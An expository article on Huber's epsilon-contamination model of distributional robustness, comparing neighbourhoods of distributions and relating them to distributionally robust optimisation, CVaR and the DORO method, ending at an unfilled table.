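# Huber's distributional robustness and the epsilon-contamination model: protecting against a change in distribution that is never specified

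## What Huber meant by distributional robustness

A statistical procedure is distributionally robust if it works nearly as well as intended when the data follow a distribution slightly different from the assumed one. Peter J. Huber gave this idea a general mathematical form in a 1964 paper, which Frank Hampel, another founder of the field, credits with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of a model's approximate validity (Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*). Huber's main device was a mixture in which most of the probability comes from the assumed distribution and a small fraction, epsilon, comes from a distribution he left unspecified. Statisticians call this the epsilon-contamination model.

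### Distributions, estimators and expected loss

A distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that a measurement might take. Suppose a laboratory weighs the same sample fifty times and describes the scatter in the readings by a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true weight mu, with standard deviation sigma. This normal distribution is the assumed model, P. The readings actually come from some true distribution F, which nobody observes directly and which P at best approximates.

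An estimator is a rule that turns the readings into a guess at an unknown quantity. The mean of the fifty readings is one estimator of the weight, and their median, the middle value, is another. A second batch of fifty readings would give a slightly different mean. The variance of an estimator is the average squared distance between such guesses, taken over many batches, and their own average. For the mean of n independent readings, the variance is sigma squared divided by n. One estimator is more efficient than another if it reaches the same variance with fewer readings. On exactly normal data, no estimator is more efficient than the mean, and the median needs about 57% more readings to match it.

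A predictive model uses facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, to make a prediction. A loss function scores each prediction against what happened, for instance by squaring the difference, and the expected loss is the average score over the distribution of cases. Like the variance of an estimator, the expected loss depends on the distribution, so the same model can have different expected losses under P and F. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes both settings in terms of a data-generating distribution and a parameter to be learned.

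### The definition and the three requirements

In *Robust Statistics*, Huber and Ronchetti (2009) note that the word "robust" has many meanings, some of them inconsistent, and use it in the narrow sense of insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions. They start from the premise that nobody believes statistical assumptions are exactly true. People use them because they make the mathematics manageable, and trust that a small error in the model will cause only a small error in the conclusions, which is false for some of the most common procedures.

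Huber was mainly concerned with what he called distributional robustness, where the shape of the true distribution differs slightly from the assumed one, usually the normal. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives three reasons to expect such differences. Instruments and people round their readings. Gross errors occur, such as a misplaced decimal point or a measurement taken on a member of the wrong population. And the analyst may have chosen the model as an approximation.

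Huber and Ronchetti write that statisticians know much less about what happens when standard assumptions other than the shape of the distribution fail, and about how to guard against it. One of these is independence. If a balance drifts through the day, each reading will have an error close to that of the reading before it. Every reading might still follow the normal curve, but the variance of the mean of fifty would be much larger than sigma squared over n. A model that changes only the shape of the distribution for single readings cannot represent this dependence.

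In the book's first edition (1981), Huber set three requirements for a good procedure, which Praxvalue's *Robust Statistics* (2013) reproduces. Its efficiency should be optimal or nearly optimal at the assumed model, small deviations from the model should impair its performance only slightly, and somewhat larger deviations should not cause a catastrophe.

A rule that always answers "ten grams" is insensitive to the data, but it fails the efficiency requirement. The mean has trouble with the requirement of stability near the model, as the example below will show. Any estimator that a few wild readings can push to an absurd value fails the last requirement. None of the three contains a number, though, and "slightly" and "catastrophe" leave room for judgement. The statistician John D. Cook points out that these are not objective properties in themselves, although there are objective ways to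 try to quantify robustness (Cook, in *Robust statistics*).

Other statisticians used the word "robustness" differently. George Box, who introduced it in 1953, held that the model should be robust and that analysts should not tamper with the data. John Tukey, the Princeton statistician whose work prompted Huber's, later looked for procedures that perform well across a wide range of heavy-tailed distributions, which produce extreme values far more often than the normal does. In *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, however, Huber (2009) still classed robustness with the methods that start from a definite model, and he considered stability in the neighbourhood of that model the overriding requirement.

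### Tukey's example

The theory started from an example about how best to measure the spread of a set of readings. The root mean square deviation, s, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The mean absolute deviation, d, is the average distance from the mean. In 1914 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington recommended d, admitting that this was "contrary to the advice of most textbooks". Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that s is about 12% more efficient for normal data, which seemed to settle the question.

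Tukey reopened the question in 1960. He supposed that each reading is "good" with probability 1 - epsilon and "bad" with probability epsilon. Good readings follow a normal distribution with mean mu and standard deviation sigma. Bad readings have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3 sigma. According to Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, Tukey asked his readers whether the efficiency of d relative to s would rise or fall as bad readings entered, and told them to think carefully before turning to the answer.

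The two measures estimate different numbers (on normal data s settles at sigma and d at about 0.80 sigma), so a fair comparison divides the variance of each by the square of its average value. In a large sample of n readings this gives

- for s: [3(1 + 80 epsilon) / (1 + 8 epsilon)² - 1] / 4n
- for d: [pi(1 + 8 epsilon) / (2(1 + 2 epsilon)²) - 1] / n

The relative efficiency of d is the first expression divided by the second. Tripling an error multiplies its size by 3, its square by 9 and its fourth power by 81, which gives the constants 2, 8 and 80 that multiply epsilon. The tripled errors do their damage through the variance of s, which depends on fourth powers. Huber and Ronchetti tabulate the resulting ratio, shown here in the last column beside the two quantities used to compute it.

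| epsilon | s: relative variance × n | d: relative variance × n | Efficiency of d relative to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.876 |
| 0.002 | 0.593 | 0.583 | 1.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.907 | 0.631 | 1.439 |
| 0.05 | 1.663 | 0.817 | 2.035 |
| 0.10 | 1.833 | 0.964 | 1.903 |
| 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 1.017 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.876 |

Two bad readings in a thousand are enough to eliminate the advantage Fisher found for the standard deviation s over the mean absolute deviation d. Tukey's paper puts the crossing point at 0.018, which Huber later corrected to 0.0018. At 5% contamination, s needs about twice as many readings as d for the same precision. This ratio declines as contamination increases further, and at epsilon = 1 it returns to its original value because every reading comes from the wider normal distribution, so the data are exactly normal again.

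Nobody would notice two bad readings in a thousand by looking at the data. A bad reading has roughly a one in three chance of landing more than three sigma from the mean, so two of them add less than one such outlier on average, while the 998 good readings produce between two and three. Tukey thought this was the main problem. He argued that analysts will catch gross departures from normality, so the practical worry is "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality". Huber (2002) quotes this phrase in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* and adds that others, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb in 1886, had modelled errors with mixtures of normals before Tukey. Tukey was the first to see how sensitive the standard procedures are to deviations that look negligible.

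Fisher's calculation is correct for exactly normal data, but Huber thought Fisher was wrong to treat the normal model as exactly true. A mixture with epsilon between 0.01 and 0.1 usually fits real errors better than the normal curve does, and Eddington's measure, d, is more efficient than Fisher's over that whole range. This does not make d a good choice, because a single extreme reading can make it arbitrarily large, and Hampel points out that better estimators of spread exist.

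The mean has the same problem, but less severely. Hampel reports that at epsilon = 0.1 in Tukey's mixture, its efficiency drops to about 70% and the median is more efficient. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 6% of readings before averaging stays above about 95% efficiency from epsilon = 0 to 0.1. Trimming therefore gives up a few per cent of efficiency at the exact normal model to protect against a possible loss of 30%.

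### Leaving the contaminating distribution open

Tukey's mixture specifies the bad readings completely, as normal, centred on the right value and three times as spread out as the good ones, but the factor of three is arbitrary. Hampel cites the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who analysed nine long series of careful observations and concluded that t-distributions with about five to nine degrees of freedom might describe their errors well. These are bell curves with heavier tails than the normal. Under them the efficiency of s lies between 40% and 83%, so the harm is much the same as under Tukey's mixture.

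Huber's step was to keep the mixture and drop the description of its second part. He wrote the true distribution as

F = (1 - epsilon)P + epsilon Q

where P is the assumed model and Q, the contaminating distribution, is unknown. To draw a reading from F, one draws from P with probability 1 - epsilon and from Q otherwise. Choosing a normal Q with three times the standard deviation gives back Tukey's example. Huber allowed for every possible Q at once and looked for the procedure whose worst result over all of them is as good as possible. Ronchetti, in *Robust inference*, describes this as a game in which Nature picks the distribution and the statistician picks the procedure.

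The formula can be taken literally, to mean that a fraction epsilon of the readings are mistakes, but it need not be. Huber and Ronchetti point out that a mixture with epsilon between 0.01 and 0.1 may simply be a convenient description of a distribution that has slightly longer tails than the normal and contains no gross errors.

Leaving Q unspecified makes robustness much harder to achieve. Let epsilon be 0.01 and let Q put all its probability on one point 10,000 sigma from mu. The mean of F is then 100 sigma from mu, and a more distant Q would move it further, so there is no bound on how far the mean can shift. The median of F, however, moves by at most about 0.013 sigma, whatever Q is.

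Huber had several reasons for accepting such a demanding standard. In 2009 he wrote that the assumed model is often quite accurate in the centre of the distribution, but that the tails of real data are "rather indeterminate and difficult to model". An analyst who replaces the normal curve with a particular long-tailed one therefore exchanges one exact assumption for another, with little evidence for the new one. Huber made this complaint about Bayesian statisticians who add parameters to their model to make it robust. He saw no reliable guidelines for choosing the larger model, and no assurance that the resulting procedure would be stable.

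Huber also treated large and small deviations from the model differently. When a deviation is large enough to show up in a standard test of fit, the analyst should diagnose it, find out what Q is and improve the model. Smaller deviations are hard to detect, and robustness should cover them "in the insurance sense". A policyholder pays a small premium without having to predict which accident will happen. Similarly, the analyst gives up a little efficiency at the assumed model without having to specify Q.

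In his 1964 theory, even Huber restricted Q to distributions symmetric about the true value. Asymmetric contamination biases an estimate by an amount that more data cannot reduce, while the random error keeps shrinking. In a very large sample the bias therefore dominates, and the best estimator is the median, which is rather inefficient. Huber later called the symmetry assumption "repugnant" and contrary to the spirit of robustness. By 1968 he had a theory for samples of fixed size that did not need it.

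Tukey's mixture specifies the contamination, so someone who adopts it can say what the protection is for and check whether the laboratory's bad readings look like that. Huber's model, unlike an insurance policy, does not list what it covers. Its bound holds for misplaced decimal points, mislabelled samples, slightly heavy tails, and many distributions that no balance would ever produce. The bound does not show which of these has happened or how likely any of them is, and it assumes that at least a fraction 1 - epsilon of the probability still follows P. This raises the question of what a guarantee against an unspecified change tells the person who relies on it. The same question arises for a predictive model whose developer has limited its expected loss over all such mixtures before anyone knows how future cases will differ from past ones.

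## Choosing the set of allowed distributions

A worst-case bound holds for every distribution in the neighbourhood but is not guaranteed to hold outside it, so its usefulness depends on which distributions the neighbourhood includes. Huber's mixture defines one such neighbourhood, and statisticians have several others. All of them shrink to the assumed model P as epsilon goes to zero, but they differ in which changes to P count as small.

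### The contamination neighbourhood

The contamination neighbourhood of P is the set of mixtures that Huber's formula allows for a given epsilon. It describes contamination that affects readings at random, whatever their value. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, gives an example with 47 stars in the direction of the constellation Cygnus. Forty-three follow one pattern of temperature and brightness, and four giants lie well away from it. The giants make up under 9% of the data, but they noticeably shift the mean and distort the ellipse that summarises the scatter.

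A lower bound on probabilities describes the same set and makes its limits easier to see. F belongs to the neighbourhood exactly when every event has at least 1 - epsilon times the probability it had under P. Every mixture meets this condition because it starts from (1 - epsilon)P and only adds probability. Conversely, if F meets the condition, subtracting (1 - epsilon)P from F and rescaling the remainder gives a valid Q. When both distributions have densities, the condition is that the ratio of F's density to P's never drops below 1 - epsilon, so the smallest epsilon that lets F in is 1 minus the lowest value of this ratio.

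With epsilon = 0.01, contamination can raise the probability of an event from 0.001 under P to about 0.011, but cannot lower it below 0.00099, so it can make a rare event much more likely but only slightly less likely. If a clerk discards the lowest 1% of the readings, assuming they are mistakes, the resulting distribution gives no probability to a region where P gives 1%. It therefore lies outside every contamination neighbourhood with epsilon below 1, even though the other 99% of the readings are intact.

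The symmetry condition in Huber's 1964 paper, which Hampel attributes to mathematical convenience, excludes still more distributions. If P is the standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the symmetric version of the set excludes the distribution that moves 1% of the probability to 1,000, but includes the one that moves 0.5% to 1,000 and 0.5% to -1,000. In the included distribution, the centre stays at zero and the variance of a single reading rises from 1 to about 10,000.

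The symmetric set describes gross errors that are as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount. Misplaced decimal points cause asymmetric errors. A weight of 12.5 grams recorded as 125 or 1.25 is either 112.5 grams too high or 11.25 grams too low. Later work allowed asymmetric errors and took into account the bias they cause. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, judged estimators by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, looked for estimates that minimise measures increasing with both bias and variance, over the full contamination neighbourhood of the normal.

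### Neighbourhoods built from a distance

Another approach is to choose a measure of the distance between two distributions and take everything within epsilon of P.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and F is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an equivalent definition. If we draw one reading from P and one from F, linking the draws so that they agree as often as possible, the distance is the probability that they differ. A total variation ball of radius epsilon therefore covers any alteration of up to a fraction epsilon of the readings, however large the alteration, even if the choice of which readings to alter depends on their values. The clerk's deletion changes the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.01.

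Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, write that total variation perturbations correspond to Huber's model. Both let a few observations change without limit, but the total variation ball contains the whole contamination neighbourhood with the same epsilon and also allows selective losses such as the clerk's.

The Kolmogorov distance between two distributions is the largest gap, over all values x, between their proportions of readings at or below x. For P and a contaminated distribution, the gap at x is epsilon times the gap between P and Q, so it cannot exceed epsilon. The *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) uses this argument to prove that the contamination neighbourhood also lies inside the Kolmogorov neighbourhood. The Kolmogorov neighbourhood allows both a few wild readings and a slight shift in all the readings, since neither changes the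 proportion below any threshold by much.

Huber also found the best estimator for a symmetric version of the Kolmogorov neighbourhood, but his solution holds only for epsilon up to about 0.03. *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extended it to larger values. In the contamination neighbourhood, the least favourable distribution (the hardest member of the set) has the shape of the normal in the centre and heavier tails, while in the Kolmogorov neighbourhood it departs from the normal shape in the centre as well.

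Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, used the Prokhorov distance because he wanted a definition that reflected the deviations that occur in practice. Two distributions are within epsilon of each other if their readings can be paired so that the members of each pair differ by at most epsilon, except in a fraction epsilon of the pairs, which may differ by any amount. The set of distributions within epsilon of the model therefore allows unlimited changes to a few observations and small changes to all of them. It covers gross errors, rounding and approximation, which are Hampel's three reasons for expecting a model to be slightly wrong. Epsilon is harder to interpret, however, because it is both a proportion and a length. An epsilon of 0.01 means 1% of the readings and a hundredth of whatever unit they are in, so switching from grams to milligrams without changing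 epsilon changes the set.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that readings must move to turn P into F. Wasserstein-2 is the square root of the smallest average squared distance, so it gives long moves more weight. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 0.1 allows every reading to move by 0.1, or 1% of them by 10, or one in ten thousand by 1,000. Gibbs and Su repeat an example in which the Wasserstein-1 and Prokhorov distances behave differently. All the probability starts at zero, and a fraction 1/n of it moves to the value n. As n grows, the Prokhorov distance from the original distribution goes to zero, while the Wasserstein-1 distance stays at 1.

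Some sets restrict only the mean and the covariance. They are easy to compute with, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* objects that they contain distributions far from the model even when the tolerances are close to zero. For example, a fair coin that pays +1 or -1 has the same mean and variance as the standard normal but takes only two values. Divergence balls, common in work on predictive models, limit the density ratio on average, whereas the contamination neighbourhood bounds it from below everywhere.

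### Five changes to a normal population

The size of a change in distribution depends on how it is measured. The table lists five changes to the standard normal distribution P. For each, it gives the smallest epsilon for which the contamination neighbourhood of P contains the changed distribution, followed by four distances from P.

| Change to the standard normal | Smallest contamination epsilon | Total variation | Kolmogorov | Prokhorov | Wasserstein-1 |
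|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every reading | none below 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.100 |
| Raise the standard deviation to 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| Lower the standard deviation to 0.9 | none below 1 | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.080 |
| Round every reading to the nearest 0.1 | none below 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Send 1% of the probability to 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 10.0 |

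A slightly miscalibrated balance might add 0.1 to every reading. If the original readings are standard normal, the ratio of the new density to the old at x is exp(0.1x - 0.005), which goes to zero as x goes to minus infinity. The epsilon-contamination neighbourhood requires this ratio to be at least 1 - epsilon everywhere, so it excludes the shifted distribution for every epsilon below 1. Even if the analyst ignored everything below -3, the ratio at -3 would be 0.74, and epsilon would have to be at least 0.26. Yet the two distributions overlap almost completely. Their densities cross at 0.05, and the total variation distance is the standard normal probability between -0.05 and 0.05, about 0.04. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1, because every reading moves by 0.1 and no pairing can have an average distance smaller than the difference in means.

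The last row, where 1% of the probability moves to 1,000, reverses the ranking. This is ordinary contamination with epsilon = 0.01, and the change is tiny by three of the distances. But the Wasserstein-1 distance is about 10, a hundred times that of the calibration error, because 1% of the probability has moved by about 1,000.

The contamination neighbourhood treats increases and decreases in spread differently. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the ratio of the new density to the old is lowest at the centre, where it equals 1/1.1, or 0.909, so epsilon must be at least 0.091. If the standard deviation falls to 0.9, the ratio goes to zero in both tails, and no epsilon below 1 is large enough. So if a laboratory buys a more precise balance, its new error distribution lies outside every contamination neighbourhood of the old one with epsilon below 1. That would rarely do any harm,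 but it shows that the set excludes some distributions close to P.

Rounding a normal variable to one decimal place puts all its probability on multiples of 0.1, to which the normal curve gives none, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. Every instrument records a finite number of digits, so strictly no recorded data come from a contamination neighbourhood of the normal distribution. In practice Huber's estimators tolerate rounding well, because a small change in a reading changes the estimate only slightly, but the contamination bound does not guarantee this. Hampel measured sensitivity to gross errors by the largest possible effect of one additional reading, and sensitivity to what he called "wiggling" by the rate at which the effect of a reading changes with its value.

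These differences also affect the bounds. According to the formula in the *Short course on robust statistics*, contamination of a standard normal can move the median by at most the 1/(2(1 - epsilon)) quantile of that normal, which is 0.052 for epsilon = 0.04. If the balance adds 0.1 to every reading, the total variation distance is still under 0.04, but the median moves by 0.1, nearly twice the bound. The formula still holds, because it covers only distributions in the contamination set and the shifted normal is outside it. With a radius of 0.04, the bound on the median would have been 0.100 for a total variation ball and 0.140 for a Prokhorov ball.

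Leaving Q open covers only changes that leave at least a fraction 1 - epsilon of P in place everywhere. This condition follows from the formula, but textbook definitions seldom state it. Nagy and the *Short course on robust statistics* both introduce the model by describing where the additional probability may come from, and readers have to work out for themselves that the model excludes an offset in every reading. This set was also chosen partly for convenience. Huber called contamination models "very handy formalizations" of the stability problem that Tukey had raised, and Hampel praised Huber's 1964 class for being general enough while "still elegantly manageable". Neither was claiming in these remarks that real deviations take this form.

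### When every observation moves a little

Chao and Dobriban argue for Wasserstein neighbourhoods with an example from pathology. A developer wants to classify tissue samples as normal or cancerous using images from several hospitals, as in the Camelyon17 dataset. Hospitals use different imaging techniques, which slightly affect every image from a given hospital rather than turning a few into outliers. Chao and Dobriban suggest that a Wasserstein distance may describe this shift more reasonably than Huber contamination does.

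The example is persuasive about the type of change but less helpful about its size, since it does not include a measure of the distance between hospitals. The distance between two weights is obvious, but the distance between two images depends on how the developer represents them. A difference in staining might be large pixel by pixel but irrelevant to a pathologist, or small but important.

Chao and Dobriban's mathematical results concern simpler problems, above all estimating a population mean. The true distribution has an unknown mean theta and a variance of at most sigma squared. The analyst must estimate theta using readings from a shifted distribution within Wasserstein-2 distance epsilon of the true one. Chao and Dobriban consider three levels of freedom for the shift. It may add the same constant to every reading, alter the readings independently of one another, or alter them in a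 coordinated way that depends on the whole sample. The minimax estimator here is the one with the lowest worst-case expected squared error.

The sample mean is exactly minimax in all three cases and for every epsilon. For n readings of a single quantity, its worst-case expected squared error is

- for a constant shift: epsilon² + sigma²/n
- for independent alterations: (epsilon + sigma)²/n when epsilon is at most sigma/(n - 1), and epsilon² + sigma²/(n - 1) above that
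- for coordinated alterations: (epsilon + sigma/√n)²

With fifty readings, sigma = 1 and epsilon = 0.1, these come to 0.030, 0.030 and 0.058. Without any shift the figure is 0.020.

The upper bounds are fairly intuitive. Altering the readings shifts their mean by the average displacement, which the Wasserstein distance limits. In the coordinated case, the worst alteration pushes every reading in the direction of the sample mean's existing error, so the two errors add up. In the independent case, the worst alteration stretches the readings away from theta when epsilon is small, which increases the variance, and pushes them all the same way when epsilon is larger, which creates bias.

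The mean is the best choice here partly because the bias cannot be removed. Readings from a population centred on theta, shifted upwards by epsilon, have the same distribution as unshifted readings from a population centred on theta + epsilon, so no estimator can tell the two cases apart. The worst-case squared error therefore never falls below epsilon², however much data the analyst collects. If the offset could be as large as 0.1, the mean is still the best choice, but neither it nor any robust alternative can remove the offset.

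This does not contradict Huber's finding that contamination ruins the mean, because the two sets contain different distributions. Moving 1% of the readings to 1,000 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein-2 distance of about 100. A set limited to a distance of 0.1 lets 1% of the readings move by at most 1 standard deviation, so it excludes the gross errors that ruin the mean.

The median does badly when the set contains every distribution within a small Wasserstein-2 distance of the original. If the 16% of standard normal readings between 0 and 0.42 all move to 0.42, the distribution shifts by a distance of about 0.1. Moving any more readings from below 0 to 0.42 then takes the median from 0 to 0.42, whereas the mean can move by only 0.1 within the same distance. Under contamination the mean does worse than the median, so which estimator is more robust depends on the set.

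Chao and Dobriban also prove that least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, is exactly minimax for prediction error when the outcomes shift in Wasserstein-2 distance. The theorem holds the explanatory variables fixed, so it does not cover a change in the kind of cases that arrive. Averaging is not best for every assumed model. If the readings are uniform over an interval of width 1 centred on theta and nothing shifts, the midpoint between the smallest and largest of fifty readings has about a ninth of the mean's expected squared error. But the midpoint depends only on those two readings, so small shifts at the edges of the interval make it inaccurate. Chao and Dobriban propose using the midpoint while epsilon is below roughly 1/n and the mean above that. They show that this rule achieves the best possible rate except in a middle range of epsilon, where a gap remains between their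 upper and lower bounds.

### Matching the set to the problem

Gibbs and Su advise choosing a distance partly for whether its interpretation suits the problem, and this is probably where a user should start. The laboratory can first write down how its readings go wrong. Copying errors and mixed-up samples can change a few readings by any amount, more or less regardless of the true value, so they fit the contamination neighbourhood. If staff discard readings that look wrong, or if the balance cannot register light samples, whether a reading is lost depends on its value, and the total variation ball is the better description. A Wasserstein ball suits a drifting calibration or a new imaging technique. The Prokhorov neighbourhood covers rounding combined with occasional blunders.

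The user can then test a candidate set by repeating the calculations in the table. For each change on the list, the user writes the change as a distribution, finds the smallest epsilon that admits it, and decides whether that epsilon is acceptable. A set that needs an epsilon of 0.26 to include an offset of a tenth of a standard deviation, even with the far tail ignored, is the wrong set for offsets, even if it is convenient.

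The median's bound rises from 0.052 to 0.100 to 0.140 as the set of allowed distributions grows, and the looser bound has no benefit if the added distributions could never occur. An analyst who worries only about gross errors gets a useful bound for the median from the contamination neighbourhood. With a larger set, the analyst would lose that bound in order to guard against offsets that a regular check of the balance already catches.

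Units also matter. A contamination or total variation neighbourhood stays the same if the laboratory switches from grams to the logarithm of grams, and Gibbs and Su note that the Kolmogorov distance has this property too. Wasserstein and Prokhorov distances do not, and using them requires first defining the distance between two readings. The choice of neighbourhood matters less for quantities with natural limits. Gibbs and Su prove that the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most the Prokhorov distance multiplied by one plus the width of the range. For a score between 0 and 1 the factor is 2, and a small fraction of wild values cannot do much damage because no two scores can differ by more than 1.

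The quantity being estimated can make a set unusable. Hampel gives the example of average income. The few enormous incomes are part of the answer, and a contamination neighbourhood that lets 1% of the probability go anywhere puts no limit on the average. He saw no remedy except to find a suitable model for the tail, or cut it off where the problem permits, and otherwise to take great care with it and "hope and pray". Estimating the weight of a sample is different, because the weight is a property of P and the wild readings come from outside P.

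The laboratory can also measure an offset directly by weighing a reference object of known mass. If their errors are independent, four hundred weighings would estimate the offset with a standard error of 0.05 sigma, and the laboratory could subtract that estimate from every later reading. The neighbourhood would then have to cover only what the reference weighings could not reveal.

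## Deciding whether unusual observations are errors or a sign of future conditions

A neighbourhood specifies which distributions count as close to the assumed model P, but not which of them produced the data or which one the analyst cares about. In the laboratory, the readings come from a contaminated distribution F and the analyst wants to learn about P. A lender that fits a model to past loan applicants is in the opposite position, because its data come from P and it wants the model to work on future applicants, whose distribution may have changed.

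Suppose five of the lender's last hundred applicants had very low recorded incomes but still repaid large loans on time. A clerk may have entered monthly incomes in a field meant for annual ones, in which case the lender should ignore these files. But the applicants could also be pensioners living off savings. If the lender is about to open a branch in a town full of pensioners, these files are its most useful ones for predicting repayment there.

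### Changes before and after the decision

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* classifies these problems by whether the change happens before or after the analyst's decision. In contamination, the data are corrupted before the decision, and the analyst has to recover a property of the clean distribution. In distribution shift, the data are sound, but conditions change once the analyst's chosen model is in use.

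Data contamination happens before the analysis begins, so the analyst can try to undo it. The review expresses this as two minimisations, one over the distributions that the data might plausibly have had before contamination and one over the estimates, to find the pair with the lowest expected loss. This approach is optimistic because it assumes that the cases an estimate fits badly are the contaminated ones.

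Jiang and Xie, whose work the review describes, showed that this approach can produce the median. They weight the squared distance of each reading from the estimate, require the reciprocals of the n weights to sum to n squared, and choose the weights that minimise the total. The best weights are inversely proportional to the distances. The total then equals the square of the average absolute distance, which the median minimises.

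With distribution shift, the distribution changes after the analyst has chosen a model, so the data don't need to be corrected for the change. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk, which is the highest expected loss over a neighbourhood of the distribution that produced the data. If the neighbourhood consists of reweighted versions of the data, the method gives more weight to cases that the model fits badly, because the future may contain more of them.

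Huber's theory and worst-case training over reweighted data are easy to confuse because both consider a worst case. Huber's worst case ranges over ways of contaminating the data, and the target is still the uncontaminated distribution P. His estimator therefore limits the influence of extreme readings, whereas worst-case training increases it.

### The mixture read backwards

A lender worried about a change in the mix of applicants can use Huber's formula with the roles exchanged:

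P = alpha Q + (1 - alpha)R

Here P is the distribution of past applicants, Q is the distribution within some subpopulation that makes up a fraction alpha of them, and R is the distribution of everyone else. Q was the nuisance in Huber's version, but here it is the distribution of interest, because future applicants might all come from it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider every Q that makes up at least a fraction alpha of P, so the lender does not have to know who belongs to the subpopulation. The highest expected loss over this set is the mean loss of the worst fraction alpha of cases, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

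A distribution Q belongs to the subpopulation set exactly when its density is nowhere more than 1/alpha times the density of P. The set therefore puts a maximum on the probability of each event, whereas the contamination neighbourhood puts a minimum on it. With alpha = 0.05, an event can become up to twenty times as likely, or disappear, but an event that never happens under P cannot happen under Q. The clerk who discards the lowest 1% of readings produces a distribution inside this set for alpha = 0.99, although it lies outside every contamination neighbourhood with epsilon below 1. Moving 1% of the probability to a value of 1,000 that never occurs under P produces a distribution inside the contamination neighbourhood for epsilon = 0.01 but outside every subpopulation set. Someone who expects new kinds of cases after deployment can instead apply Huber's formula to the future distribution,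 as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does.

If the observed data follow a contaminated distribution F, the clean distribution P is a subpopulation of F with a share of 1 - epsilon. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) uses the same set of subpopulations to handle both errors and future changes. Minimising the expected loss over the set cleans the data, and maximising it prepares for a change in the population's mix.

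### A hundred cases

Suppose that, of 100 past cases, the lender's model has a loss of 1 on 95 and a loss of 20 on the five unusual ones. The mean loss is (95 + 100)/100 = 1.95. Trimming the worst 5% gives a mean of 1, and averaging only the worst 5% gives 20. Trimming discards the same five cases whose loss an analyst would minimise to guard against the worst subpopulation.

The two calculations also lead to different models. Suppose a model must predict the same number for every case, and the loss is the squared error. Of 100 cases, 95 have the value 0 and 5 have the value 10.

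- After trimming the worst five cases, the best prediction is 0.
- Over all the cases, the best prediction is their mean, 0.5.
- For the worst 5% of cases, the best prediction is 5, where every case has a loss of 25.

Predicting 5 raises the mean loss over all the data from 4.75 to 25. That increase could be reasonable if the next population might consist entirely of tens, but if the tens are typing errors, it makes the predictions much worse with no benefit. Duchi and Namkoong prove a general version of this result for mixtures of normal populations. As alpha goes to zero, the estimate moves from the overall mean to the point that minimises the loss in the worst population, even though the procedure has no information about which case belongs to which population.

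Epsilon is a proportion, so setting it to 0.05 does not determine which prediction is right. Both analysts can accept that 5% of the cases are unusual, but they disagree about where those cases came from and whether more will occur. The losses contain no information about either question.

### When the hardest cases include errors

Real data often contain both errors and unusual but genuine cases. A lender's records may include some mistyped incomes and also some real pensioners. Worst-case training is then risky, because it concentrates on the hardest cases, which are a mixture of mistakes and neglected people.

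In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much the mistakes matter, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training cases. They trained a small neural network in the ordinary way, by minimising the mean loss, and with two worst-case methods. One minimised the CVaR, and the other minimised the worst-case risk over a ball defined by the chi-squared divergence. Both worst-case methods were less accurate than ordinary training, overall and in the worst of four overlapping groups (White, Others, Male and Female), and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimisation itself was working.

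They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining 4,049, worst-case training was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training performed only slightly worse, but worst-case training again became unstable and performed poorly.

The label-flipping experiment is the stronger evidence, because Zhai and colleagues knew which labels were wrong, whereas in the removal experiment they knew only which cases were hard to fit. They acknowledge that their procedure may not remove every outlier or keep every valid case, and a fifth of the data is a lot to treat as outliers. Reoffending is hard to predict, and many of the removed people may simply have done something unlikely.

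Their remedy, which they call DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), trims first and then takes the worst case. In each batch of training cases, the algorithm drops the fraction epsilon with the highest losses and computes the worst-case risk on the rest. In the lender's example with alpha = 0.05, the result depends heavily on how much it trims:

| Fraction trimmed (epsilon) | Mean loss of the worst 5% of the remaining cases |
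|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 16.4 |
| 0.02 | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 |

The lender still has to decide how many of the five cases are errors, and the procedure assumes that the errors have the highest losses. If the mistyped incomes had a loss of 15 and the real pensioners a loss of 20, a small epsilon would remove pensioners and keep errors.

Zhai and colleagues also compared the methods on two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first over all test cases and then in the worst group.

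| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | Trimming, then CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
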